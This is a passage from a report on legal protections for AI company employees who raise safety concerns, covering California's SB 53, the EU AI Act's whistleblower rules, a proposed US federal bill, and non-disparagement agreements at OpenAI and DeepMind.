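Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients. The most relevant one for the large AI companies is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer in the sales department who discovers the same danger as a safety researcher probably doesn't qualify.

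SB 53 protects the employee only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53 itself. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

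SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the people who use it regular updates, similar to those in the Illinois law. A safety researcher at one of these companies who reports a catastrophic risk therefore has a right to an answer, which Alex Turner did not have at Google, though the company can still decide to do nothing.

The rule on reporting violations of SB 53 may be the more useful one, because the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the earlier example, a researcher's company planned to give outside testers nine days with a model instead of the promised four weeks. If the published framework includes that promise, the researcher can report a breach of the law. Quoting the company's own commitments was already the most persuasive way to object, and in California it may also be the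 safest.

If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. That would help in a case like the one at OpenAI in January, where the reasons for the dismissal are disputed, but only if the concern met the catastrophic threshold, which objections to a risky product feature often won't.

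From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. A company with 50 or more workers needs an internal channel, and has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond. People may also go straight to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports online since late 2025. If the authorities fail to act in time, or the danger to the public is imminent, the directive also protects people who go to the press. An employer who punishes a whistleblower has to prove that it had other reasons.

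These rules are broader than California's, but the AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes, so staff who object to a defence contract can't rely on it. DeepMind's London employees are outside the EU. British law protects workers who report lawbreaking or danger to people's health or safety, but it may not cover objections to a lawful contract.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists it as still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment had not reached a vote when Sayidali and colleagues described it in August.

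The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if there is no catastrophe or broken law. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach as an example of the gap in current law. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the breach and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any current law would have protected that employee.

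### When a group is safer, and when one person is

American labour law favours groups, while whistleblower law works just as well for one person as for a group. The table applies both to invented cases in California and gives the likely outcomes under the rules as of late 2026.

| What happens before the company dismisses them | Labour law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten engineers write jointly to the chief executive about compulsory night shifts | Protected | Not covered |
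| Ten engineers publish a letter against a military contract | Probably not protected | Not covered |
| The same ten mainly demand that nobody should have to work on the contract | Possibly protected | Not covered |
| One safety tester tells the attorney general that a model could help people make a nerve agent | Probably not protected, as the tester acted alone | Protected |
| The same tester tells a newspaper instead | Probably not protected | Not covered |
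| One researcher privately asks the chief executive to give up a military contract | Not protected | Not covered |

The campaigns against military contracts are almost entirely unprotected by law. Employees who join them depend on being hard to replace, on acting in large numbers, or on the company's fear of looking vindictive. A private appeal has no more legal protection than a public letter, but executives seldom have a reason to punish an employee who hasn't embarrassed anyone.

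### Agreements that buy silence

Some employees face no penalty for speaking out until they leave. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, even though doing so put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned.

Such terms also reduce the influence of people who stay. A private appeal has more force if the executive knows that the employee could resign and explain why, as Turner did. If everyone who leaves has to keep quiet, the company loses a worker but avoids the publicity, and colleagues deciding whether to follow don't hear the reasons.

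Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI could take back shares from departing employees who refused to promise not to criticize it, and the staff were angry. Within days, Sam Altman gave up the policy and the company released former employees from the promise. Companies usually take much longer to give up contracts. OpenAI had little to lose, since few outsiders would have defended the terms and every employee stood to gain from the change.

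In June, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members in response. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for offering few details, but acknowledged that their agreements might have kept them from saying more. Companies and legislators have met the signers' four requests unevenly.

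| Request in 2024 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of earned pay for it | OpenAI dropped its terms. Anthropic promised in October 2024 not to use such terms to discourage safety concerns. DeepMind had a lifelong ban until Google eased it in November 2026 |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California and Illinois require anonymous internal channels that report to directors. No company is known to offer a route to an independent body |
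| A culture of open criticism | OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024. The three researchers it dismissed in 2026 say that colleagues are now afraid to speak |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | No large developer appears to have promised this |

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to grant, because an employee who publishes information about a dangerous flaw may also help people exploit it, and the company has no say over whether the other routes have failed. An independent body that could receive the information without publishing it would remove much of the need for this request. Safety staff already talk to METR and similar organisations as part of their work, but after the OpenAI dismissals they have reason to get written permission first.

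DeepMind's change is less secure than OpenAI's, because staff who signed the old contract have only an executive's word that Google won't enforce it. Anyone planning to rely on that promise would be safer getting it in writing before resigning.
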